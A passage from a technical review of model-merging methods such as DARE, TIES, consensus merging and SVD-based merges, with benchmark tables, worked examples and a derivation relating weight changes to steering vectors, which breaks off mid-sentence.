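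For a single model, random dropping usually preserved performance better than keeping the largest entries, and its advantage grew with the share of entries removed. This casts doubt on the assumption behind trimming, that small entries can be removed with little effect. Each small entry may matter little alone, but together they may contribute usefully to the output. Trimming removes all of them, while DARE keeps a random sample and scales it up to compensate for those it drops.

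Adding DARE vectors gives the ordinary merge plus random noise, because each DARE vector equals its original task vector on average. DARE therefore removes no spillover on average. The argument for using it in merging is that sparse vectors rarely overlap. With $p = 0.9$ and two task vectors, both entries survive at only 1% of coordinates, and exactly one survives at 18%. But it isn't obvious why DARE should help, unless a later step such as sign election works better on sparse vectors.

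Yu and colleagues merged three models based on Llama 2 13B, for instructions, mathematics and code:

| Test | Sum | Sum with DARE | TIES | TIES with DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (instructions) | 69.0 | 69.3 | 65.9 | 72.5 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 58.5 | 56.5 | 62.6 | 58.0 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| HumanEval (code) | 18.3 | 23.2 | 22.0 | 29.3 |
| MBPP (code) | 29.8 | 31.6 | 30.4 | 31.4 |

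DARE improved the instruction and code scores and lowered the GSM8K score with both methods. In the smaller models BERT and RoBERTa, it changed the average by less than one point with each of five merging methods, and slightly lowered it with one.

The paper reports as a headline result a 19.6% gain on MBPP from merging the instruction and code models, but that gain is relative to the code model, which was weak. The merged model scored 33.0 and the code model 27.6. The same merge without DARE scored 32.4, and the instruction model alone scored 34.0.

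DARE also breaks down when $p$ is very high or the task vector is large. The variance of each entry is

$$\text{Var}[\hat\tau_i] = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\tau_i^2$$

which is 9 times the squared entry at $p = 0.9$ and 99 times at $p = 0.99$. As Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *DARE the Extreme*, people drop the entries only once, so an average over many imaginary draws is no guarantee for the one they get. With 99% of the entries gone, BERT's score on the grammar task CoLA fell from 56.2 to 4.3, and its accuracy on the two-way sentiment task SST-2 fell from 90.3% to 51.0%, about what guessing would give.

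Deng and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance with a smaller multiplier. The standard multiplier at a 99% drop rate is 100, but the best values were about 56 for CoLA and 30 for SST-2. Choosing the multiplier on held-out data brought the scores back to 49.0 and 85.6, respectively. A smaller multiplier makes the vector too short on average, but it also reduces the noise, which does more damage than the shortening at such high drop rates.

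Yu and colleagues showed the effect of a large task vector using a coding model fine-tuned from Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained on a further 500 billion tokens. They computed the task vector relative to Llama 2 instead of Code Llama, so that it included this extra training. Dropping 10% of the vector lowered the model's HumanEval score from 63.4 to zero.

### Consensus merging

Wang and colleagues blame task interference more than colliding entries, so their fix, consensus merging, removes the entries most likely to disturb other tasks. It starts from the masks described earlier, which mark where a task's own change is large compared with the other tasks' combined change. Consensus merging counts how many masks $m_t$ include each coordinate, and keeps that entry of the sum only if the count is at least $k$:

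$$\tau_{\text{consensus},i} = \begin{cases}\tau_{\text{sum},i} & \text{if } \sum_t m_{t,i} \geq k\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Usually $k = 2$, which removes both the catastrophic and the selfish entries. The result is a single model for all the tasks, so unlike the original masks, it doesn't require knowing which task an input belongs to.

In the small example above, the plain sum is (0.6, 1.4, 0.2, 0.02). With the mask threshold $\lambda_t$ set to 1 for each task, only task 1's mask includes the first weight, and two masks include each of the others. Consensus merging therefore gives (0, 1.4, 0.2, 0.02). It removes the first entry to reduce the risk to the other tasks, whereas TIES keeps the full 0.9 to preserve the information in task 1's large change. Consensus merging leaves the near-cancellation at the third weight unchanged because it ignores signs.

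Despite this disagreement, the two methods scored about the same on eight image tasks with ViT-B/32, with TIES at 75.1% and consensus merging at 75.0%, compared with 70.8% for the sum. Perhaps much of the benefit comes from removing a good part of the sum, and less from choosing exactly the right entries. With twenty tasks, consensus merging scored higher, at 65.4% compared with 63.4% for TIES.

Applying consensus masks to a TIES merge raised the score from 62.8 to 69.1 on eight question-answering tasks with T5-large, but slightly lowered the scores on the image tasks with ViT-B/32. Trimming and sign election leave more entries that only one task uses, so deleting them all discards important changes. Wang and colleagues found that $k = 1$, which removes only the entries no task uses, worked better with TIES.

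### Directions instead of single weights

TIES, DARE and consensus merging all treat a task vector as a long list of separate numbers. Qiu, Wu and Yao (2025), in *Superpose Singular Features for Model Merging*, object that this ignores the structure of the weight matrices, which make up most of a model. All the entries of a weight matrix work together to turn an incoming activation into an output.

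The singular value decomposition, or SVD, splits any matrix into simpler parts that each do one thing. For one layer's weight change $\Delta$, it gives

$$\Delta = \sum_r \sigma_r\, u_r v_r^\top$$

Each part has an input direction $v_r$ and an output direction $u_r$, called singular vectors, and a strength $\sigma_r$, called a singular value. For an activation $x$, the part takes the component of $x$ along $v_r$, multiplies it by $\sigma_r$, and adds that amount of $u_r$ to the output. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. *Decom-Renorm-Merge* (2025) describes the whole matrix as a rotation, a rescaling and another rotation.

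A direction may be a better unit than a single weight because one learned change usually spreads over many weights. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a layer to respond to the sum of its two inputs by pushing the output towards (0.8, 0.6). Trimming this change to its two largest entries gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.8\\ 0.6 & 0.6\end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.8\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (1, 1), the output was (1.6, 1.2) and is now (1.6, 0). The layer still responds to the same input, but its output points 37° away from its original direction. The SVD represents this change as a single part, which a method can keep or remove whole.

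A task vector can be approximated well with a few of these parts. Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025), in *Task Singular Vectors*, kept the strongest 3% of the parts in each layer of ViT-B/32, and average accuracy over twenty tasks fell by 1.5%. For a square matrix, storing 3% of the parts takes about 6% as many numbers as storing the full matrix.

Directions also make spillover easier to see. Suppose tasks A and B each change a layer by a single part. When an input points along A's direction $v_A$, the summed change produces

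$$(\Delta_A + \Delta_B)\,v_A = \sigma_A u_A + \sigma_B\,(v_B \cdot v_A)\,u_B$$

The second term is B's change acting on A's input. It is zero when the two input directions are perpendicular, even if the matrices overlap or conflict in sign at individual weights. If the input directions are the same, B's change acts at full strength. If the two changes are also equally strong, B's doubles A's when their output directions match and cancels it when they are opposite. This analysis covers only one layer, and real inputs contain directions that are common to every task.

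### TIES in a shared set of directions

In *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots*, Stoica, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) merged LoRA models by using the SVD to find better coordinates in which to apply existing merging methods. LoRA models merge less well than fully fine-tuned ones. Given the same inputs, LoRA updates for different tasks produced activations that were much less similar to each other than those from full fine-tuning.

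Their method, KnOTS, places the tasks' updates for a layer side by side and applies one SVD to the whole block:

$$[\Delta_1, \Delta_2, \dots, \Delta_n] = U\Sigma\,[V_1^\top, V_2^\top, \dots, V_n^\top]$$

All the tasks now share the output directions in $U$ and the strengths in $\Sigma$. Each $V_k$ contains the input patterns that drive each shared direction for task $k$. KnOTS merges the $V_k$ with an existing method such as TIES, then multiplies by $U\Sigma$ to recover ordinary weights.

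If one merges the $V_k$ by plain addition, the result is exactly the ordinary sum of the updates. The change of coordinates therefore does nothing by itself. It matters only for steps such as trimming and sign election, which treat each coordinate separately. Running TIES with and without KnOTS is thus a direct test of which coordinates suit it better. The scores are percentages of the separate models' accuracy:

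| LoRA models merged | Sum | TIES | TIES with KnOTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, eight image tasks | 63.7 | 63.7 | 68.0 |
| ViT-L/14, eight image tasks | 74.4 | 75.2 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, six inference tasks | 90.2 | 90.0 | 92.9 |

TIES was hardly better than adding the vectors when applied to the original weights, but gained about three or four points when applied in the shared directions. This is good evidence that individual weights are poor units for trimming and sign election, at least with LoRA. The advantage was still four points when Stoica and colleagues raised the LoRA rank to 768, the full width of the model, so it doesn't depend on the updates being low-rank.

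The result depends on which directions the tasks share. Stacking the updates vertically, so that the tasks shared input directions instead of output directions, scored only 65.4 on the first set of tasks. *PGSB* (2026) criticises KnOTS for never building a shared basis for inputs and outputs together. It also notes that KnOTS has to run its SVD on full-sized matrices, which loses some of LoRA's efficiency.

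### Separating and balancing directions

TSV-Merge, the method of Gargiulo and colleagues, tries to remove the overlap between tasks' directions. For each layer, it works as follows:

1. Apply the SVD to each of the $T$ tasks' weight changes and keep the strongest $1/T$ of the parts.
2. Collect the input directions from all the tasks in one matrix and the output directions in another.
3. Replace each matrix with the closest one whose columns are all perpendicular.
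4. Rebuild the weight change with the original strengths and add it to the base model.

The third step separates the tasks, but it moves every direction a little. Suppose two tasks have input directions 60° apart. An input along the first task's direction then triggers the second task's change at 50% strength. Replacing the two directions with the closest perpendicular pair moves each one outwards by 15°. The same input now triggers its own task's change at 97% strength and the other task's at 26%, which is about half the original spillover. When two tasks have nearly the same direction, each must move much further, by almost 45°. Separating them could do harm if the shared direction was useful to both.

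*No Task Left Behind* (Marczak, Magistri et al., 2025) addresses a different problem, which arises when several tasks change similar directions. The plain sum makes those directions very strong and leaves the rest weak. Among the eight image tasks, the two digit datasets and the traffic signs reinforce one another, as do the two satellite datasets, while cars, textures and scenes get less of the merged vector.

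Their method, Iso-C, applies the SVD to the sum and replaces every strength with the average strength:

$$\Delta_{\text{Iso-C}} = \bar\sigma \sum_r u_r v_r^\top$$

For example, strengths of (8, 2, 1, 1) would become (3, 3, 3, 3). An extended version, Iso-CTS, also replaces the weakest fifth of the directions with task-specific ones that may be missing from the sum.

To support this, Marczak and colleagues measured how much of each task's weight change lies within the main output directions of the merged weight change. Tasks with a higher share kept more of their improvement from fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.88. Cosine similarity between the task vector and the merged vector showed no clear relation to the improvement. They also gradually equalized the strengths, starting from those of the plain sum, and both the share and the accuracy rose steadily. This intervention is better evidence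 than the correlation, though changing the strengths could also affect accuracy in other ways.

The following accuracies are for the same fine-tuned CLIP models, merged with each method:

| Method | ViT-B/32, 8 tasks | ViT-B/32, 20 tasks | ViT-L/14, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.3% | 56.1% | 65.2% |
| Sum of task vectors | 70.8% | 60.5% | 74.0% |
| TIES | 75.1% | 63.4% | 75.7% |
| Consensus merging | 75.0% | 65.4% | 79.0% |
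| TSV-Merge | 85.9% | 77.1% | 87.7% |
| Iso-C | 86.3% | 75.5% | 87.6% |
| Iso-CTS | 86.2% | 78.1% | 90.1% |
| Separate fine-tuned models | 92.8% | 91.3% | 94.7% |

The methods that use directions work much better. With twenty tasks on ViT-B/32, TIES keeps about a fifth of the improvement from fine-tuning, while TSV-Merge and Iso-CTS keep about three-fifths. But these are all image-classification tasks on one family of models, and Marczak and colleagues list the lack of language tasks as a limitation.

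### Which directions should a merge keep?

TSV-Merge separates the tasks' directions and Iso-C balances the directions of the summed weight changes, yet the two score about the same with eight tasks. Researchers have since questioned parts of both methods. TSV-Merge keeps each task's strongest parts, which best approximate that task's weight change when it is considered alone. But *AdaRank* (2025) reports that the strongest parts can also interfere most with other tasks, so adding one sometimes harms the other tasks more than it helps its own. It therefore argues against keeping a fixed number of top parts for every task and layer.

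*When Shared Knowledge Hurts* (2026) gives a reason to correct strong directions. If several tasks learn the same direction, adding their vectors counts it several times. On the eight image tasks, the merged model's strongest directions were too strong and others were too weak, compared with the values that would best reproduce the separate models' outputs. This pattern appeared with several merging methods. It supports reducing the strongest directions, as Iso-C does, but not necessarily making all directions equally strong.

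*Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging* (2026) introduces a still newer method, CUSD, which treats the directions that tasks share separately from those that belong to one task. CUSD needs models with the same base architecture, and sometimes held-out data to choose a setting. The paper measures interference as the squared distance between the merged weight change and each task's own weight change, divided by the squared length of the task's weight change. This measure is a doubtful guide to behaviour. For eight perpendicular task vectors of equal length, the unchanged base model scores 1 and the plain sum with a coefficient of 0.3 scores 1.12, which makes the plain sum worse than not merging. Yet on these image tasks the plain sum is much more accurate than the base model.

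## Do the merging fixes hold up on recent models?

If a merging fix doesn't work reliably on weights, there is little reason to expect it to work on steering vectors. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 test the fixes on newer models. TIES does worse than a plain average in one study, matches it in another, and beats the plain sum by a wide margin in two more. Differences in how far each method moves the weights explain much of this apparent disagreement.

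### Merging public language models

The largest of these tests comes from Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. They used Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B. For each model, they downloaded twelve fine-tuned versions that other people had published for purposes such as mathematics, home automation, Italian, finance and the removal of refusals. They merged random subsets of two to ten versions, fifteen of each size, and then all twelve. They scored every merged model on sixteen standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

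The table gives the change in accuracy from the base model, in percentage points, averaged over the four models. Model Stock averages the fine-tuned models, then moves the result back towards the base model by an amount that depends on the angles between the fine-tuned models.

| Method | 2 merged | 4 merged | 8 merged | 12 merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.50 | +0.87 | +1.02 |
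| TIES | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.17 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −1.75 | −2.00 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.23 | −2.70 | −5.36 |

Of these methods, only plain task arithmetic gave reliable and noticeable gains. With six or more versions, every model it produced beat its base model, but only by about a point. TIES and Model Stock barely changed the base model's accuracy. TSV-Merge and Iso-C, which did so well on the image tasks, made the language models worse, and the damage grew with the number of versions. Hitit and colleagues also tried Subspace Boosting, which strengthens the weaker directions of the merged weight change. Combined with task arithmetic, it gained 1.07 points with twelve versions but lost 4.52 with two.

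Beating the base model is a different goal from keeping each specialist's skill. The fine-tuned versions scored 1.1 points below their base models on average, and only a quarter of them beat their base model. Task arithmetic also beat the best single fine-tuned version for three of the four base models, but for both Qwen models even that best version was worse than the base model. Because the benchmarks are general, the main experiment doesn't show whether a merged model could still control a smart home or write good Italian.

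In a smaller experiment that did test specialities, Hitit and colleagues took three medical and three mathematics versions of each Qwen model and compared merging all six with merging only the three from one field. On Qwen3 8B, the scores were nearly the same either way with every method. On Qwen3 4B, task arithmetic and TIES also lost almost nothing from mixing the fields, while Iso-C lost more. The plain merge suffered little interference here, so TIES had little chance to improve on it.

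### Why the scaling coefficient can decide the result

In Hitit and colleagues' software, the method they call task arithmetic averages the task vectors instead of only summing them, then applies a coefficient of 1. They ran TIES with a coefficient of 0.1. The two coefficients aren't directly comparable, because the methods produce vectors of different lengths before scaling.

Two perpendicular task vectors of length 1 are enough to show the problem. Suppose that their entries are independent and normally distributed, and that we skip trimming, so that only sign election and the disjoint mean are at work:

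| Combination | Length | Cosine similarity with each task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Sign election and disjoint mean | 1.11 | 0.59 |
| Plain sum | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The plain mean and the plain sum point in the same direction, so they are one method with two coefficients. Sign election gives a different direction, but its vector is also 57% longer than the mean and 22% shorter than the sum. If researchers run every method with a coefficient of 1, a method can win because its vector happens to have a better length rather than a better direction. A fair comparison therefore tunes each method's coefficient, ideally on data not used for the final scores.

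Hitit and colleagues varied the coefficient for both the average and TIES when merging all twelve versions. The average was about equally accurate with any coefficient from 0.1 to 1.9, and became much worse only at 10. TIES was best at 0.1, the smallest value they tried, and became steadily worse as the coefficient rose. Because they varied the coefficient for both methods, their comparison of the two is reasonably fair, although they chose the settings on the same benchmarks they report.

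They suggest that unrelated changes largely cancel in an average, leaving a vector too short to do much damage. Trimming and sign election prevent some of this cancellation. When Hitit and colleagues stopped dividing by the number of models, task arithmetic became sensitive to the coefficient too, and accuracy fell quickly as the coefficient rose. The method that gained reliably in their study is therefore a version of task arithmetic that makes only small changes to the model.

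The comparison is much less fair to TSV-Merge and Iso-C. Hitit and colleagues ran both with a coefficient of 1 and report no search for a better one. The two methods often moved the weights a distance of 100 to 300, and further in the 8B models, while the other methods generally stayed under 50. Hitit and colleagues suspect that this distance caused the damage.

For Iso-C, the extra distance most likely comes from applying the method to the sum of the task vectors, which for twelve models is twelve times as long as their average. It can't come from the method's main step, because replacing all the strengths in a weight change with their average never makes the change longer. In the earlier example, the squares of the strengths (8, 2, 1, 1) add up to 70, while those of (3, 3, 3, 3) add up to only 36. The losses in the table show that Iso-C is easy to misuse on language models, but not that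 it would fail with a suitable coefficient.

### The best recent result for TIES

The strongest evidence in favour of TIES comes from Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*. They merged versions of Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that reads a text and a multiple-choice question and picks an answer in one pass, without generating text. They trained a general model and four specialists separately, all from the same released version of Laya. Each specialist's data was mostly the general model's data, plus one additional type. The four specialists learned to handle, respectively, misleading option names, requests to a human-resources department, planted instructions that name a wrong answer, and long irrelevant text.

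Here each task vector is a specialist's weights minus the general model's weights. Khan and colleagues measured how much of each specialist's gain over the general model remained after merging, and averaged this over the four skills. They also counted the answers on the general tests that differed from the general model's. The TIES merges below keep the top 20% of entries.

| Merge | Answers changed | Gain kept | Change in general accuracy |
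|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming without sign election | 5.2% | 31% | +0.5 points |
| TIES, coefficient 0.5 | 5.5% | 36% | +1.1 |
| Plain sum, coefficient 0.25 (the average) | 8.8% | 52% | +1.7 |
| Sign election without trimming | 10.4% | 59% | +1.9 |
| TIES, coefficient 1 | 11.0% | 64% | +1.5 |
| Plain sum, coefficient 0.5 | 13.4% | 75% | +1.1 |
| TIES, coefficient 1.5 | 13.4% | 76% | +1.1 |
| Plain sum, coefficient 1 | 24.1% | 42% | −9.0 |

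The best TIES merge kept 76% of the gains (95% confidence interval 63% to 89%), and a plain sum with a coefficient of 0.5 kept 75% (62% to 88%). The two merges also changed the same share of answers and had the same effect on general accuracy. The average and the full sum, which are the plain sum with coefficients of 0.25 and 1, kept 52% and 42%.

The table as a whole supports this reading. The gain kept rises with the share of answers changed, whichever method produced the change, until the full sum overshoots. Trimming alone probably does poorly more because it leaves a short vector than because it removes important entries. Sign election keeps no more of the gains than a plain sum that changes equally many answers, though we would expect it to keep more if it picked out better directions.

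Khan and colleagues picked the best settings on the test questions, so both 75% and 76% are probably a little optimistic. The results also vary between training runs. When they replaced one specialist with a copy trained from a different random seed, the gain kept by the average moved by up to 8 points, and that of the full sum by up to 23. Joint training on all the data was far ahead of every merge, at 116% and 120% in two runs. (It can exceed 100% because each specialist sees only its own extra data.)

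TIES did have one practical advantage over the plain sum. At its usual coefficient of 1, it kept 64% of the gains without hurting general accuracy, while the plain sum lost 9.0 points of general accuracy at the same coefficient. When DARE dropped 90% of entries and rescaled the rest, the loss was 9.5 points, which fits the earlier point that DARE reproduces the plain sum on average.

### High sign agreement can be an accident

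Khan and colleagues found that the specialists' task vectors agreed in sign at 88% of the coordinates where both had large entries. Most of this agreement comes from how the researchers computed the vectors, so it is weak evidence that the specialists learned compatible changes, which would help merging.

Some of the weight changes in a training run are accidental and depend on the random seed. All four task vectors subtract the same general model, so they all contain that model's accidental changes with the sign reversed. If each run's accidental changes are independent and of the same size, subtracting the same model from any two runs gives differences with a cosine similarity of 0.5, even if the runs have nothing else in common. Two retrainings of the general model, each minus the original, had a cosine similarity of 0.50. The four task vectors averaged 0.45.

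For two vectors with normally distributed entries and cosine similarity $c$, the expected share of coordinates with the same sign is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(c)}{\pi}$$

With $c = 0.45$ this gives 65% agreement, and Khan and colleagues measured 66.5% over all the coordinates that both specialists changed. Agreement is higher among large entries because a small difference can't flip their signs. A better test compares the same recipe across seeds, subtracting a different general model each time. In that test, the similarity for the specialist in misleading option names was only 0.04. Khan and colleagues estimate that about 3% of a specialist's vector, by squared length, is the skill and the rest is accidental.

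The shared reference probably also helps explain why the full sum failed. If $\theta_g$ is the general model and $\theta_1$ to $\theta_4$ are the specialists, the full sum gives

$$\theta_g + \sum_{k=1}^{4}(\theta_k - \theta_g) = \theta_1+\theta_2+\theta_3+\theta_4 - 3\theta_g$$

In the sum, what all five models learned is added four times and subtracted three times, so one copy remains. But the sum also contains each specialist's accidental changes at full strength, and three times the general model's accidental changes with the sign reversed. Averaging the task vectors avoids this because it gives the average of the four specialists.

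### Sign election between nearly perpendicular vectors

Specialists' task vectors can be nearly orthogonal when there is no shared fine-tuned model to subtract. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* used reinforcement learning to train two LoRA versions of Qwen3-8B to operate simulated apps, one on easy tasks and the other on harder ones. Their task vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.10, far above the value of under 0.0001 for random LoRA updates but far below the value of about 0.8 for two checkpoints of the same training run.

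The signs agreed at 51.9% of the coordinates that both models had changed, which is close to chance. The formula above gives the same 51.9% for a cosine similarity of 0.06. The near-chance agreement therefore reflects the fact that the two vectors are almost perpendicular, and the signs give little further information about what the tasks share.

In this situation, sign election chooses almost arbitrarily between two unrelated changes. When two vectors have opposite signs at a coordinate, TIES keeps the value with the larger magnitude and discards the other. This happens at about half of the coordinates where both values survive trimming. But a slightly larger magnitude is poor evidence that the weight matters more for that task.

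The small calculation above suggests that this does some harm. For perpendicular vectors, sign election lowers the cosine similarity with each task vector from 0.71 to 0.59, and about 29% of the merged vector's squared length points in directions that belong to neither task. No other rule could do better than the plain mean by this standard. The squares of a vector's cosine similarities with $n$ perpendicular vectors can't add up to more than 1, so a vector equally similar to all of them has a cosine similarity of at most $1/\sqrt{n}$ with each. The plain mean of vectors of equal length reaches that limit. Similarity in weight space is only a rough guide to behaviour, but it gives no reason to expect election to help.

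The behavioural results are too noisy to answer the question. On 168 test tasks, the TIES merge completed 14.3%, the RAM+ merge 15.5% and a jointly trained model 16.1%, with no statistically significant differences. RAM+ averages the entries both specialists changed and amplifies those only one changed. Both merges passed a significantly smaller share of each task's checks than the jointly trained model, at about 0.45 compared with 0.54. The experiment included neither a plain average nor a search over coefficients, so its conclusion that TIES amounts to little more than averaging here rests on the geometry rather than a direct comparison.

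Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *To Route or to Adapt?*, did make that comparison, with a model that plans a car's path. They merged four LoRA experts, each trained for a different site, and tested the result in three places that none of the experts had seen. The mean absolute cosine similarity between the task vectors was 0.065. The scores are the car's largest planned sideways movement from the direction of its starting lane, so lower is better:

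| Planner | Average sideways movement |
|---|---|
| Best single expert | 17.9 m |
| Plain average | 21.8 m and 22.3 m in two evaluations |
| TIES, top 50% of entries | 22.4 m |
| TIES, top 20% of entries | 22.5 m |

TIES was not measurably better than averaging, since repeated evaluations of the same average already differ by half a metre. Li and colleagues argue that nearly perpendicular vectors leave TIES few sign conflicts to resolve. That explanation is incomplete, because unrelated vectors disagree in sign at about half of the coordinates where both are non-zero. Conflicts are rare because trimming leaves few such coordinates. If two vectors each keep a random 20% of their entries, both are non-zero at only 4% of coordinates and they conflict at 2%. If they each keep 50%, they conflict at 12.5%. The planner's results were the same at both settings, so giving TIES more conflicts to resolve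 didn't help.

This test has the same weakness as the main language-model experiment, because it doesn't measure how well the merged planner kept each expert's skill at its own site. Li and colleagues also don't report searching over the scaling coefficient for TIES.

### Which methods survive when a merge collapses?

TIES looks much better in experiments that push merging until it fails. Zhu, who found that removing the cross-term did not repair collapsed merges, also compared four methods on those merges. The table gives average results for six LoRA task vectors in Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a coefficient of 1.5. A single-task model scored about 0.91 on the code test.

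| Method | Code score | Output-side interference | Distance from specialists' activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 0.84 | 0.93 | 26.7 |
| Trimming only | 0.73 | 0.77 | 31.2 |
| Plain sum | 0.42 | 0.64 | 38.1 |
| Sum with DARE | 0.18 | 0.68 | 44.7 |

The measure of output-side interference adds the task vectors' separate effects on the model's next-token scores to get a prediction for the merged model. It then divides the gap between that prediction and the merged model's actual probabilities by the size of the separate effects. In the table, the method that worked best has the highest value, which is the reversal mentioned earlier. When Zhu compared all four methods with the same prediction, their values differed by at most 0.015 even though their code scores differed by 0.6 to 0.9, so the measure could not show which merges had collapsed.

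The interference measure did somewhat better in Qwen2.5-7B, where it ranked the methods correctly in seven of nine settings. But in the setting with the most damage, its values covered a range of only 0.06 and no longer matched the ranking. The measure also depends on how the prompt is worded. With two task vectors, putting the same requests in an instruction template reduced the measured interference about twentyfold, mainly because the separate effects in the denominator grew, while the gap itself did not shrink. A low value can therefore come from the choice of prompt instead of a good merge.

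The high code score for TIES is harder to interpret, because Zhu gave every method the same coefficient. A disjoint mean of several task vectors is usually shorter than their sum, so TIES probably changed the weights less. Reducing the coefficient also prevents most of the damage. At a coefficient of 1, the six-task sum lost 0.12 on average, compared with 0.49 on code at 1.5. Zhu likewise suggests that trimming methods work here by limiting the size and spread of the weight change. TIES also came first in the 7B model, where it solved 41% of the programming problems and the plain sum solved 13%, but both methods again used the same coefficient, 2.

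### When does sign election help?

The five studies differ in whether they give each method a suitable coefficient:

| Models merged | Coefficients tested | TIES compared with plain addition or averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 12 public versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 | Several for each method | Worse with four or more |
| 4 Laya specialists | Several for each method | Equal at the best settings |
| 2 Qwen3-8B specialists for app tasks | One | No plain merge to compare |
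| 4 driving experts | One | Equal |
| 3 to 6 Qwen2.5 specialists | The same for every method | Much better when the merge collapses |

TIES shows no advantage in either of the studies that varied the coefficient for each method. The best evidence for an advantage is still the modest gain that Yadav and colleagues found on fully fine-tuned T5 and CLIP models after tuning both methods, though sign election was only one part of the method they tested. The benefit doesn't seem to extend to LoRA models. In the KnOTS experiments on those models, TIES hardly beat the sum when it was applied without a change of coordinates.

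Merging more models doesn't make sign election more useful. As Hitit and colleagues increased the number of merged versions from two to twelve, the gain from averaging grew to one point, while the gain from TIES stayed under 0.2 points. On Qwen3 8B, TIES scored 0.16 points above the base model with four versions and 0.08 points below it with twelve.

Sign election ought to work best when the task vectors overlap a great deal. If most of them contain the same useful change and a few have the opposite sign by accident, a vote can identify the right sign and remove the accidents. The ten BERT models fine-tuned on the same task are close to this case, yet TIES beat the plain sum there by less than a point. Task vectors in these studies are more often nearly perpendicular, so they have no shared change that a vote could identify.

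TIES is easiest to defend when someone has no data for choosing a coefficient and would otherwise add the task vectors at full strength, although a plain average is simpler and also safe. None of the five studies includes the control described earlier, which removes the same number of entries without regard to sign. Without it, a good score for TIES is weak evidence that resolving sign conflicts helps, and the same would be true if TIES scored well on steering vectors.

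## When does changing weights amount to adding a vector to activations?

Fixes for task vectors are more likely to help with steering vectors if both kinds of vector change a model in similar ways. This requires the weight change to be small and to shift the activations by roughly the same vector for every input. Within a single layer, ordinary fine-tuning often meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second seems to depend on what the model learned.

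### One linear layer

Most of a transformer's weights belong to linear layers. A linear layer multiplies the incoming activation $h$ by a weight matrix $W$ and may then add a constant vector $b$, its bias:

$$h_{\text{out}} = Wh + b$$

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use this formula to compare several ways of changing a model. For a layer with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, and a LoRA update of rank $r$, the shifts are:

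| What changes | Shift in the layer's output | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and bias | $\Delta W\,h + \Delta b$ | $d_{\text{in}}d_{\text{out}} + d_{\text{out}}$ |
| Weights, through LoRA | $BA\,h$ | $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ |
| Steering vector | $\Delta b$ | $d_{\text{out}}$ |

Adding a steering vector is therefore equivalent to changing a bias. Llama models have no biases in their linear layers, so steering adds a term that ordinary fine-tuning cannot change directly.

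*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) notes that a fine-tuned bias is usually added before the layer's output joins the residual stream, while a steering vector is usually added after. For a constant vector, adding it at either point gives the same result, unless the model rescales the layer's output before it joins the stream, as Gemma 2 does.

The simplest weight change is a LoRA update of rank 1, $\Delta W = u\,a^\top$. It works like a single part of the SVD and shifts the output by

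$$\Delta W\,h = (a \cdot h)\,u$$

In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) describe a rank-one weight update as a steering vector with an input-dependent coefficient. An update of higher rank is a sum of such terms. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) interprets LoRA the same way, with the matrix $A$ as a set of conditions and $B$ as the set of steering directions they switch on.

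We can split the effect of any weight change in one layer into a constant part and a part that varies. If $\bar h$ is the average incoming activation, then

$$\Delta W\,h = \Delta W\,\bar h + \Delta W\,(h - \bar h)$$

The first term is a fixed vector and could serve as a steering vector. The second term averages to zero over the inputs, and no fixed vector can reproduce it. In one layer, changing the weights is therefore equivalent to adding a vector to the extent that the first term accounts for the effect of the weight change.

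### Many layers at once

A task vector usually changes many matrices in many layers, and the effects of these changes pass through every later layer. Kunda and colleagues turn such changes into steering vectors by working out how an activation changes when the scaling coefficients rise slightly from zero.

Suppose that task arithmetic adds $n$ task vectors with coefficients $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$. Let $h(x, s)$ be the merged model's activation at some chosen layer for the prompt $x$. At $s = 0$ it is the base model's activation. The first-order approximation around that point is

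$$h(x,s) = h(x,0) + \sum_{k=1}^n s_k\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial s_k}(x,0) + r(x,s)$$

Each derivative is a vector with one entry for each dimension of the residual stream. By the chain rule, it is the sum of the effects of all the matrices that task $k$ changes, each carried forward by the base model's layers. Apart from the remainder $r$, the formula looks like steering, with a coefficient times a vector for each behaviour.

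The derivatives still depend on the prompt, so Kunda and colleagues average them over $M$ prompts:

$$v_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^M \frac{\partial h}{\partial s_k}(x_m, 0)$$

The average is the fixed vector with the smallest mean squared distance from the individual derivatives. The vectors $v_1$ to $v_n$ are the columns of a matrix $V$, and the combined steering vector is $Vs$. Any smooth merging method that matches adding the task vectors to first order around $s = 0$ gives the same $V$. Corrections that matter only when two behaviours are both present have no first-order effect.

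The method makes two errors. The first is the remainder, which has the bound

$$\|r(x,s)\| \leq \frac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_i \sup \|H_i\|\Big)\|s\|^2$$

Here $H_i$ contains the second derivatives of entry $i$ of the activation with respect to the coefficients, and the supremum takes their greatest size between 0 and $s$. The second error comes from using one vector for all prompts. If $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives for prompt $x$, then

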